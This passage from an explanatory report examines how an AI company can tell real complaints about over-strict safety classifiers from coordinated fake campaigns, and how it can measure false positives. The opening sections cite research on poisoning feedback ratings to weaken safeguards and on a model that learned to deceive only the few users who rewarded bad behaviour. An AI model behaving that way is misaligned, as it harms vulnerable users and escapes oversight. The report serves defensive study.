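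But the experiment had no safety reward to counteract the false ratings, no filter to remove them and no staff to test the model before release. The model was also far smaller than current commercial ones. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test any private safeguards companies may have. Their results are a good reason for a lab to run the same kind of test on its own training process, but they don't show how many false ratings would be enough to affect that lab's model.

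### Safer ways to combine ratings

Removing dishonest raters helps a great deal if a company can identify them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe material. When half the contributors were trolls who gave wrong labels, its error rate was 31%. Removing all the trolls' data reduced this to 8%, compared with 4% when everyone was honest. Trolls who only marked unsafe material as safe, as a campaign for looser safeguards would want, caused an error rate of 21%. The 8% is a best case because the researchers knew who the trolls were.

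A company can also limit how much any one source contributes. Nie and colleagues removed very similar prompts and capped each character at 3% of the conversations. They took these steps to keep their data varied, but the same steps would also weaken a campaign that repeated one complaint.

Limits on each account work similarly. Suppose 900 honest users each rate one refusal, and 40% of them give it a thumbs-down. Fifty fake accounts submit 20 thumbs-down ratings each. If the company counts every rating, the share of thumbs-down rises from 40% to 72%. If it counts one rating per account, the share rises only to 43%. But if the campaign has 1,000 accounts, the share reaches 72% even with the limit.

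Another approach is to assume during training that the ratings may be wrong. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, proposes a method that allows for a range of possible errors in the measured preferences. The paper warns that the trained model may still preserve or amplify undesirable preferences if that range is too narrow or the feedback behind it is biased. A coordinated campaign could cause this because its errors all push the ratings in the same direction.

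Averages can hide a change that affects only some users. In simulations described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), only 2% of users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from context and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. A lab that looked only at its overall refusal rate could likewise miss a safeguard that had weakened on one topic, so it needs to test dangerous topics separately.

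The most reliable protection may be to use ratings to choose which conversations trained reviewers examine, and let the reviewers decide whether each refusal was wrong. False ratings could then waste reviewers' time but couldn't directly train the model. Reviewers would also need a random sample of conversations without complaints, because users seldom give a thumbs-down to a harmful answer they wanted.

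## Checking whether the complainants are real and independent

Trained reviewers can judge a refusal without knowing who complained about it. But to decide how much weight to give a surge of complaints, a company needs to know how many separate people are behind it. Several tests can help, though most also make honest users look suspicious.

### Asking the named complainants

The most direct test is to contact the named senders, which works best if staff choose complaints at random and quote to each person the complaint sent in their name.

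The Southern California air district wrote to 172 people, according to Takemura, to check whether they had sent emails opposing its gas-heater rules. Only five replied, two confirming that they had and three denying it. A spokeswoman said that so few confirmations did not allow a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

She was right, partly because five replies are too few to estimate the denial rate precisely. Three of the five were denials, or 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 15% to 95%.

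Even that wide range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, and nobody knows what the other 167 would have said. If all of them had sent their emails, only three of the 172 emails were false, or 1.7%. If none of them had, 170 were false, or 98.8%. In general, if a share *r* of people reply and a share *d* of those deny the complaint, the share of false complaints in the sample lies between

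*r* × *d* and *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't reply. Writing to more people narrows it only if a larger proportion of them reply. The last two rows of this table are invented and keep the denial rate at about 60%.

| | People contacted | Replies | Denials | 95% interval, if repliers are typical | Possible share of false emails in the sample |
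|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The district's audit** | 172 | 5 | 3 | 15–95% | 1.7–98.8% |
| **A sample 100 times larger** | 17,200 | 500 | 300 | 56–64% | 1.7–98.8% |
| **The same sample, with 80% replying** | 172 | 138 | 83 | 51–68% | 48–68% |

With 500 replies, the district would have had a precise figure, but it might still have been badly wrong. If people whose names the campaign had misused were ten times as likely to reply as genuine senders, because they were angry, a 60% denial rate would mean that only 13% of the emails were false. If they were a tenth as likely to reply, because the enquiry looked like a scam, the same denial rate would mean that 94% were false.

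Even three denials justify a closer look, and Takemura reports that the district is considering a "more aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments. To get more replies, an organisation can write within days from an address people recognise, then try another channel for those who don't answer. It would do better to contact 200 people repeatedly than to email 20,000 once.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a much larger audit, *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), of comments that ten agencies received between 2013 and 2017. GAO sent a two-question survey to thousands of people whose comments it had picked at random. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48% to 87% of commenters confirmed their comments and 5% to 30% denied them, with margins of error of nine percentage points or less. At the agency with the fewest confirmations, roughly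 a fifth or more must have neither confirmed nor denied their comments, perhaps because they couldn't remember a comment from years before. Most comments at eight of the agencies had no email address, so GAO could not check those.

Even the best agency had about 5% denials, so a few denials don't prove that a campaign is under way. An AI company could audit a sample of ordinary complaints every few months to learn its normal denial rate.

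#### Stolen names and invented ones

Journalists and researchers also audited the 2017 comments on net neutrality. The Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake* reports that the Wall Street Journal surveyed nearly a million people, most of them named in those comments, and that nearly 7,800, less than 1% of those contacted, said the comments were fake. But when Grimaldi and Overberg (2017), the reporters on the investigation, sampled 2,757 people whose email addresses appeared on one set of 818,000 comments, 72% said they had nothing to do with those comments. The smaller figure is a minimum because it counts everyone who didn't reply as genuine, and the larger one covers only one set of comments.

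The share of fake comments a survey finds also depends on which comments it covers. Grimaldi told NPR, the American public radio network, that about 40% of the people surveyed about a Labor Department rule had apparently not filed the comments under their names. According to the transcript, WUNC's *'WSJ' Analysis Shows Fake Comments Submitted To Government Agencies* (2017), the reporters had first excluded comments on seemingly legitimate letterheads, so the 40% doesn't apply to everything the department received.

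Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes another audit, in which Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied making their comments, compared with 4% of the supposed opponents. Techdirt concluded that nearly all the comments against repeal were real.

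That conclusion was wrong. New York's attorney general later found 9.3 million fake comments on that side, most of them submitted by one student under false names. The audit missed them because its 4% figure included only people who answered its emails, and invented people can't answer. Many emails to addresses on that side had bounced. An auditor should report bounced emails separately and treat a high rate of them as a warning.

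Contact audits detect stolen names well but invented ones poorly. They are weakest against sock puppets with working email accounts, because whoever runs the accounts can confirm every complaint. An audit would be most useful to an AI company when the complaints come through a third party, such as a trade association with a file of its members' experiences.

### Duplicate text and timing

A company can also look for complaints that repeat one another. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, such as how often each word or character occurs, and compares two lists **u** and **v** by their cosine similarity:

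similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

The result is 1 when the two texts use the same items in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, applied this to 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center. They treated two comments as the same if their similarity was at least 0.95. They found that 94% of the comments appeared more than once, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. The threshold was strict. A single extra sentence lowered the similarity to exactly 0.95 in one of their examples and below 0.95 in another.

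The data scientist Jeff Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or close matches in the same proceeding, but Fortune (2017) reports that he considered many of them "legitimate public mailing campaigns". Repetition is normal in such campaigns. Form letters also made up 76% of the comments in an earlier consultation on net neutrality, in 2014, according to the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

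Kao's strongest evidence was a set of about 1.3 million comments supporting repeal. Each comment was unique, but he found that they shared the same underlying sentences. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, explains that a program had apparently swapped in synonyms. This attempt to disguise the shared text was better evidence of deception than the repetition, because the organiser of an honest petition has no reason to hide that signatories used the same text. Varied wording would be weaker evidence today, because campaign companies offer AI tools that personalise messages for real supporters.

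Another option is to discard the duplicates and read what remains. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, used the 800,000 comments that Kao had identified as unlike any form letter, and reported that 99.7% opposed repeal. According to Education Week (2018), that figure comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, of which all but three were opposed. The sample was large enough, since sampling error would put the true figure between about 99.1% and 99.9%. But the figure covers only people who wrote their own comments, and they probably cared more than those who signed a form letter. According to VICE, Singel also cautioned that the other comments were not all fake.

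His method depended on original text taking some effort to write. A language model can now produce any number of original complaints, so a company that kept only original ones might discard complaints from thousands of real people who signed a shared letter and keep the fabricated ones.

When the Environmental Protection Agency receives identical letters, it posts one with a note of how many arrived and treats them all as one piece of information, according to the political scientist Steven Balla in E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*. The agency can therefore consider the argument without knowing which signatures are genuine. An AI company could do the same with a complaint about a filter, and investigate the signatures only if their number would affect its decision.

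#### Sudden bursts

The timing of comments can mislead, because even a large burst may be legitimate bulk filing. Hitlin and colleagues found more than 100 occasions on which at least 25,000 comments arrived in the same second. The largest burst, of 475,482 comments, came at 2:57:15 p.m. on July 19, 2017, and nearly all of them supported net neutrality. Hitlin and colleagues considered such bursts a sign of automation but added that there was nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk.

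The day after Pew published these findings in November 2017, Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind the text of the July 19 comments, gave an innocent explanation. Its *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) says that the group collected the comments through its website and submitted them together in a file, using a bulk-upload option that the FCC encouraged. The group was defending its own campaign, but a bulk upload would produce this pattern whether the names were real or false.

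Slower surges often have obvious causes too. The FCC received more than 2.1 million comments in the five days after the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to write to it, and 1.4 million on a day of protest that many websites had joined. Honest protests usually begin right after the event that provoked them, as the GPT-4o protests did when OpenAI removed the model. Before treating a surge as suspicious, an AI company should therefore check whether it had just released a model, changed a filter or appeared in the news.

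The contact details were more informative than the timing. Hitlin and colleagues found that more than 8 million comments came with temporary email addresses, which people can create for a few hours and abandon. Another 7,513 gave the address example@example.com. Only 3% of all comments had definitely passed the FCC's check that the email address worked. Some people use temporary addresses to avoid spam, especially when a website will publish what they enter, but few people who want a reply would give a made-up address.

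### Detecting AI-written text

Staff may not be able to identify fabricated complaints reliably by looking for AI writing. In a study by Dawkins and colleagues, people recognised posts from a specially tuned model only 54% of the time. Dawkins and colleagues also tested people on the untuned version of the model and tried several automated detectors.

| | Posts from GPT-4o as released | Posts from GPT-4o after tuning on real tweets |
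|---|---|---|
| **People** | 61% correct | 54% correct |
| **GPTZero, a commercial detector** | 94.5% correct | 49.4% correct |
| **A detector trained on the same model's posts** | 99.9% correct | 71.6% correct |

Half the posts in the automated tests came from people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPTZero did well at first, but no better than guessing once the model had learned to imitate ordinary users. The last detector in the table needed thousands of labelled examples from the model it was meant to detect, which a company facing an unknown campaign wouldn't have.

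When people are right only 54% of the time, their judgment that a complaint is AI-written is almost no evidence that it is. If they mistake AI writing for human writing as often as the reverse, that judgment has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2. It should raise a 10% probability that AI wrote the complaint to about 12%.

These results are for tweets and for models from 2024. Detectors may do better on a complaint of several paragraphs, since longer texts give them more evidence, but newer models' text may be harder to recognise. Dawkins and colleagues note that detectors may wrongly flag writing by some groups more often, including people with different language skills. Someone writing in a second language is also more likely to need a chatbot's help with a complaint.

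Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of limited help, because many honest people use AI to write complaints and dishonest people can write them without it.

Consistency over time might be a better clue. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models play political characters with fixed opinions and manners. The models stayed in character so reliably that he suggests investigators look for accounts that are unusually consistent across different subjects. A lab would need several messages from each account to check this, and it could wrongly flag real people who complain about everything in the same tone.

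### Looking for coordinated accounts

Investigators can compare accounts, rather than judge messages one at a time, and look for groups that behave more alike than chance would explain. How well this works is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts in real data. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by planting their own campaigns. They added between 5 and 20 invented channels to real data from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service, without posting anything on Telegram itself. A language model wrote the campaign posts and, as cover, about ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel.

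They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | AUC | Where it did worse | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical text** | Channels copied the same post | 1.00 | Each channel reworded the post | 0.36–0.53 |
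| **Time of posting** | Channels posted within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Channels posted over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| **Similar words** | Reworded posts shared distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | The claims were vague | 0.74–0.80 |
| **Similar meaning** | Four campaign posts per channel each day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post per channel each day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked best, even when half of a campaign was in Russian and half in English. But a high AUC can be misleading when fake channels are rare. In each of the quieter campaigns, at most one of the ten most suspicious-looking channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, it would flag eight campaign channels and about 32 ordinary ones, so four in five flagged channels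 would be ordinary.

The detector also made more mistakes with some groups than others. In that test, it wrongly flagged 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged tended to repeat material from the same sources. Among an AI company's users, the equivalent might be members of one forum, customers of one reseller or students on one course.

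Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where language models played the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, which made them look like part of it. Real complaints may become alike in the same way as more honest users write them with AI.

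In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) combined measures of vocabulary, timing, repeated phrases and similarity of meaning, and concluded that no single measure was enough. One channel whose posts were very similar in meaning came last on the combined score. But the study had no confirmed campaigns to test against, so it can't show how often the combined score is right.

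A company would find it harder to use these methods on complaints than Antonakaki and Ioannidis did on Telegram. Their detectors could compare two weeks of posts from each channel, but most people complain only once. To learn more about someone who has sent one message, a company has to look at something other than the text.

### What only the company can see

Outsiders had to judge the net neutrality comments by their wording, timing and email addresses. An AI company often knows much more about complainants, including when they opened their accounts, whether they have ever paid and whether they used the product before complaining. If someone claims to have lost a week's work but their account shows no requests to the model, they are mistaken, used another account or invented the story.

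Staff can make most of these comparisons without reading anyone's conversations, but they need a fair comparison group. Suppose 55% of the accounts complaining about a new filter are less than a month old. If a successful launch has just brought in many customers, and 50% of all accounts using the model that week are equally new, the complainants' account ages are unremarkable. If only 8% of accounts are that new, the company should find out why so many new accounts are complaining.

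The company can also easily count one clue several times. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a complainant is fake, and then notices that the account is new, unpaid and rarely used. If the clues were independent and each was four times as likely for a fake complainant as for a real one, the combined likelihood ratio would be 64 and the chance would rise to 77%. But most honest newcomers haven't paid and have done little yet. If being unpaid and rarely used adds nothing to being new, the ratio is still 4 and the chance is only 17%.

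Signs that one person controls many accounts are usually more useful than signs that one account is odd. If fifty complainants share a payment card, for example, staff should ask why before acting, because a university department might be paying for all the accounts.

Account records also have limits. A campaign can pay for subscriptions or use accounts that someone else opened long ago, which costs more but makes its complainants look legitimate. The company may know nothing about the people who use its model through another firm's product, because thousands of them can appear in its records as one business customer. It may also be unable to link a social media post to an account. Failing to find a complainant in the records is therefore weak evidence that the person doesn't exist.

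### Honest users who look fake

A company's most likely mistake is to treat coordination as fraud. Real users share templates, follow the same influential people, complain on the same day and ask chatbots to improve their writing, so each of the tests above would flag some of them.

Even someone with excellent information can assume that online posts are fake. In September 2025 Sam Altman read a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) quotes his X post about the thread, in which he wrote that he assumed "it's all fake/bots", although he knew that Codex was growing quickly and that the trend was real.

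He suggested several reasons for his reaction: real people had picked up the habits of AI writing, heavy internet users tended to change their opinions together, and social media rewarded exaggeration. He also said that "other companies have astroturfed us so I'm extra sensitive to it", and that the thread probably included some bots. He gave no names or evidence for the astroturfing, and a chief executive has an interest in blaming competitors. His remark is a reason to take the possibility of astroturfing by rivals seriously, but it doesn't establish that it happened.

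Altman doubted his first impression because he had figures for Codex usage. Without them, he might have dismissed a real trend. He also had reason to want to believe what he was reading, because it was praise. A manager who reads hundreds of similar complaints about a safeguard would find it even easier to decide that they were fake.

His point about language has some support. Lake describes research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin that examined videos, podcasts and written texts. The researchers found a surge in words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in the 18 months after the chatbot appeared. If people have started to talk like chatbots, a company can't safely treat that style as a sign that a machine wrote a complaint.

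A company can make allowance for coordination without accusing anyone. Statisticians do this when they survey people in groups, such as members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between any two answers is *ρ*, then *n* answers contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With 1,000 complaints and a correlation of only 0.05, the result is about 20. All 1,000 people may be real and sincere, but if they learned about the problem from the same viral post, the company has far fewer than 1,000 separate observations of it. The true correlation will seldom be known, though staff can get a rough idea by tracing how many different forums, events or templates the complaints came from.

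This discount applies to the evidence that a fault exists, not to the number of people affected. If 1,000 paying customers sign one letter because the same filter blocks their work, the company still has 1,000 unhappy customers.

### Proving identity

Many of these uncertainties would disappear if every complainant had to prove who they were. The easiest check is to email each complainant a confirmation link. This stops people from using an email address they can't access, and it would have blocked many of the fake net neutrality comments. It does little against someone who can open new email accounts. Phone numbers are harder to obtain, and passports or driving licences are harder still.

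Stronger checks also deter honest people. A user may not want to attach a legal name to a complaint that a chatbot refused questions about abortion, drug use or an abusive partner. Some users have no suitable documents, and others live under governments that punish people for asking certain questions. The company would also have to protect the documents it collected. If they leaked, another fake campaign could use the names, as some of the fake net neutrality comments used names from a data breach.

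Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to reduce this drawback. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, then gives that person a secret digital credential. When the person signs in to a company's service, software combines the credential with the service's name to produce a code. The person gets the same code every time, so the company can count each person once. Each company gets a different code, so companies can't use the codes to track someone across services, and if the cryptography is well designed, none of them learns the person's name.

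The issuer still has to establish that each person is unique, and much of the privacy risk remains in that step. World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting such data there. An issuer can rely on government documents instead, but this excludes people without them. People can also lend or sell their credentials.

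Such a credential shows only that a complainant is a person, not that the person is independent or honest. A campaign that paid 1,000 real people to submit invented complaints would pass the check. But finding and paying them would cost much more than creating 1,000 accounts.

Most complaints don't justify the effort of verifying who sent them. A company can accept anonymous reports of possible faults because staff can investigate a fault whoever reports it. It needs stronger proof that complainants are real and independent only when it intends to rely on how many there are, and even then it could make verification optional and compare the complaints of verified and unverified users.

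### Penalties for unfounded complaints

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend the processing of notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn the person first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period.

The platform must also consider each case individually, taking into account how many unfounded complaints the person made, what share of their complaints was unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Someone who sends 100 reports, five of them groundless, is therefore in a different position from someone who sends only five, all groundless. The platform must explain its policy in its terms and conditions.

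The article applies to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information for users and distribute it to the public at their request. These include social networks, app stores and online marketplaces, but most small businesses are exempt. A chatbot that answers only the person who asked probably doesn't fit the definition, although a feature for publishing its answers or images might. The complaints the article covers are also mainly reports of illegal content and appeals against decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, so it is unlikely to cover an ordinary complaint that a model refused a harmless request.

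An AI company could still adopt a similar rule voluntarily. Because the rule would count only manifestly unfounded complaints, it would protect users who were merely mistaken, and the warning would give them a chance to explain. But the rule works only against people who complain repeatedly under one identity. If a campaign invented 1,000 users who each complained once, none of them would reach the limit. A biologist whose work the filter blocks every day might come close to it if staff kept misjudging her complaints.

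## Checking whether the complaint is true, and what should follow

Whoever sent a complaint, staff still have to find out whether the refusal happened and whether it was wrong.

### From one complaint to an error rate

Staff can start by checking the logs for a session that the safety classifier flagged, from the complainant's account, at about the right time and on the right subject. Finding one shows that the classifier intervened, but not that it was wrong to. If they find none, the complaint may still be true, because the user may have complained from a different account, or the chatbot may have declined the request itself without the classifier flagging anything.

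Next, staff can replay the request on the versions of the model and classifier that were running at the time. They need the whole conversation, because the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check everything the model reads. Anthropic says this includes memory, files and web search results, so something the user never typed can cause a block. One replay may not be enough, because a model words its answers differently each time and some classifiers also read the answers. If the classifier blocks a request one time in five, a single replay will miss the fault 80% of the time, while ten replays will all miss it only 11% of the time.

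An expert then has to judge whether the block was wrong, such as a toxicologist for a question about toxins. An expert who knows that a session drew an angry complaint may lean towards the user, or against the user if they have heard that the campaign may be fake. The company should mix these sessions with others and hide which ones drew complaints. It should also have two experts grade some of the same sessions. If they often disagree, the written rule is probably unclear, and a classifier trained on it will be inconsistent too.

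These steps test particular complaints. To learn how often the safeguard goes wrong, the company needs a random sample of all the sessions the safeguard flagged, including those nobody complained about. Unlike a set of complaints, this sample doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

### An invented day

Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions in a day and its classifier flags 2% of them, or 200,000. Experts grade a random sample of 1,000 flagged sessions and find that 640 (64%) were harmless. The margin of error is 3 percentage points, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 128,000 sessions that day (between 122,000 and 134,000).

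The company also receives 4,000 complaints, and staff match 2,500 of them to flagged sessions. Even if the classifier was wrong in all 2,500, only about 2% of the wrongly flagged sessions led to a complaint. If complaints doubled the next day but the sample still showed about 128,000 wrongly flagged sessions, the company would have no reason to think the classifier had become stricter.

One topic makes up 40% of the complaints but only 3% of the wrongly flagged sessions.

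| | The disputed topic | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaints** | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| **Wrongly flagged sessions (estimate)** | 3,840 | 124,160 |
| **Complaints per 100 wrongly flagged sessions** | 42 | 2 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. About 19 of the 640 harmless sessions in the sample were on the disputed topic, so the true share could be from 2% to 5%, but not 40%. The complaints are therefore a poor guide to where most wrongful flags occur, and a company that wanted to help as many users as possible would start with other topics.

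The gap doesn't prove the complaints are fake. People whose jobs depend on the topic have more reason to complain than people who are just curious, and they may all read the same forum or each complain several times.

The gap also doesn't prove that the classifier treats the topic fairly. If users had only 5,000 harmless sessions on it that day, the classifier wrongly flagged 77% of them. If they had 400,000, it wrongly flagged about 1%, slightly less than the 1.3% on other topics. To find out which is closer, the company has to sample both flagged and unflagged sessions on the topic. It should also take a larger sample of the flagged ones, since 19 sessions are too few to show which kinds of question get wrongly flagged.

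The 1,500 unmatched complaints may be more revealing. Suppose 1,300 of them concern the disputed topic. Then 81% of the complaints about that topic have no matching session, compared with 8% of complaints about other topics. Staff should first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a reseller whose customers don't appear individually in the records. If they find none, and the complainants can't supply a date or a copy of the conversation, staff have good reason to suspect that someone invented the incidents.

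None of this measures false negatives, and random sampling doesn't help much. If experts graded 1,000 of the 9.8 million unflagged sessions and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 29,000 sessions a day. To measure false negatives, the company has to send known harmful requests to its classifier and count how many get through.

### Comparing claims with records

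OpenAI once disproved a popular story about its product by examining the supposed evidence. On June 18, 2024, a post on X included what looked like an error message, which appeared to expose a Russian "troll", a paid online agitator, whose GPT-4o credits had run out. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the message contained invalid JSON, a common data format, and got the model's name wrong. OpenAI concluded that the message could not have come from its models and that someone had probably written it by hand.

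By then the story had spread widely. One screenshot showed the original post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and led journalists to contact OpenAI.

If OpenAI had checked only whether the account holder used its models, it might have believed the story, because this person, probably in the United States, had used them to write argumentative replies on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat. The invalid code was strong evidence but not conclusive by itself, because another company's software can garble a genuine error message. OpenAI could also look at what its models had written for the account, which outsiders couldn't do. A company can similarly check whether a screenshot of a refusal matches the wording and model name its product was using on the date shown.

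Complaints can also be sincere and numerous but wrong about the cause. In December 2019 an investor named Brian Sparks asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, to recall Tesla cars, claiming they accelerated by themselves. He eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes, and argued that their volume indicated "a severe and systemic malfunction". Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reports that he held a short position in Tesla shares, so he would have profited if the price fell.

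His motive didn't settle whether the cars were faulty. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) compared the complaints with the cars' own records of speed, pedal position and braking. It found no evidence that the car was to blame in any of the 118 crashes with such data. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes it reviewed, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down, and in 90% the driver hadn't braked at all. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

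Those drivers may well have believed what they reported. One said they had stopped to wait for a garage door to open when the car surged forward. Video from the car showed it had never stopped. In another case, the owner was outside the car when it moved, so nobody could have pressed a pedal. NHTSA found that the motors were off and that the car had probably slid down a snowy driveway.

Logs can be misleading too. An outside analyst developed a theory of the fault from one car's crash recorder. But the recorder's report gave acceleration with the plus and minus signs reversed, so the car seemed to be slowing down when it was speeding up. NHTSA noticed the error because those readings contradicted the car's speed. An AI company should also compare one record with another before telling a user that the logs disprove a complaint.

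The review also had gaps. NHTSA examined no crash data for 99 of the 217 crashes it considered, because the data weren't available or it didn't obtain them. If a fault in the car had caused 2% of the crashes, there would still have been about a 9% chance of finding no example among the 118 crashes whose data it examined. Much of the evidence also came from Tesla, which had an interest in the outcome. But NHTSA requested repair histories for 204 of the cars as well, and found only two with faults in the relevant parts, neither of which had caused a sudden acceleration.

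A later petitioner argued that the design of Tesla's controls makes drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA denied that petition as well, but an AI company should still check whether its own product's design leads users to make mistakes. If hundreds of users mistake a usage limit for a safety block, the filter may be working correctly, but the notice is probably confusing.

### Measurements from outside the company

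Outsiders without access to a company's logs can send a model harmless questions and count how many it refuses. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test like this from June 2026. The tester asked Fable 5 to answer 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and its classifier blocked 43. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120 through the same software, so neither the questions' format nor the software caused the blocks.

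The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The tester emphasised that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with only 15 questions on each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A much safer conclusion is that the classifier was blocking most high-school biology questions.

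That test took place before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. Anyone could repeat it with the same 120 questions to see whether the update helped people studying for exams.

Professional testers found very different rates at around the same time. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives several:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result for Fable 5 |
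|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Analysis** | Share of tasks in its general index that went to the fallback model | About 8% |
| **Agents' Last Exam** | Share of long, complex tasks that Fable 5 refused | About 35% |
| **Vals AI** | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. These figures could all be right, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary conversations. None of them is a false-positive rate, since Anthropic intended to block some of those tasks.

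The testers' results also show how much a fallback reduces the effect of a block. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Refusals on these questions therefore did little harm to a user who received the fallback answers, but a great deal to a developer whose software stopped. A company investigating a complaint should find out whether the person complaining received fallback answers or had their software stop.

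Companies also publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of several models on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Staff tested each model both through the API, which developers use to build products, and with the extra instructions it receives on claude.ai.

| | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
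|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1** | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| **Fable 5** | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| **Opus 5** | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test but blocked 36% of the exam questions in the outside test, probably mainly because Anthropic ran its test without the classifiers it uses in the finished product. Anthropic's figures are a useful measure of how often the model itself refuses, but they don't measure how often the classifiers block a biologist's requests.

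Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests but handled harmful ones worst. Anthropic says most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail intended to reduce harm. Its graders were deliberately strict about such answers. On claude.ai the trade-off was less clear. Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and did about as well on harmful ones, while Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5 on both.

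When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate ones more often.

### What the checks miss

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, so if a user waits two months to complain, staff may have no record of the session to check the complaint against. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists reducing false positives among the stated purposes of keeping this data.

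Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system in development for business customers with an exemption from data storage. It would keep the records in the customer's infrastructure and run automated monitoring there. Anthropic's experts might still have to ask the customer for the text of a disputed request. A sample of stored sessions could miss the users with the most serious complaints, because a drug company with secret research is more likely than a student both to want such an exemption and to trigger a biology filter.

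People who give up also gradually disappear from the records. Suppose biologists have 10,000 harmless sessions a day and the classifier blocks 60% of them, or 6,000. A month later, most of the biologists have left, and those who remain have only 2,000 sessions a day. The classifier now blocks 1,200, which is 80% fewer, even though it hasn't improved. A company that tracks the percentage blocked won't mistake this drop for an improvement, but the percentage will also fall if the biologists who stay are the ones with the easiest questions. Testing the classifier on the same set of questions every month avoids this problem.

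Companies also choose what counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". It deliberately blocks some legitimate professional work because the same skills could help an attacker, so those blocks don't count as false positives. Anthropic also says that biology was among the areas with its lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, which may well be true after the August update. But if Anthropic applied the same definition, a virologist whose harmless research the classifier blocked wouldn't count. Companies should report both unintended blocks and the harmless work they chose to block.

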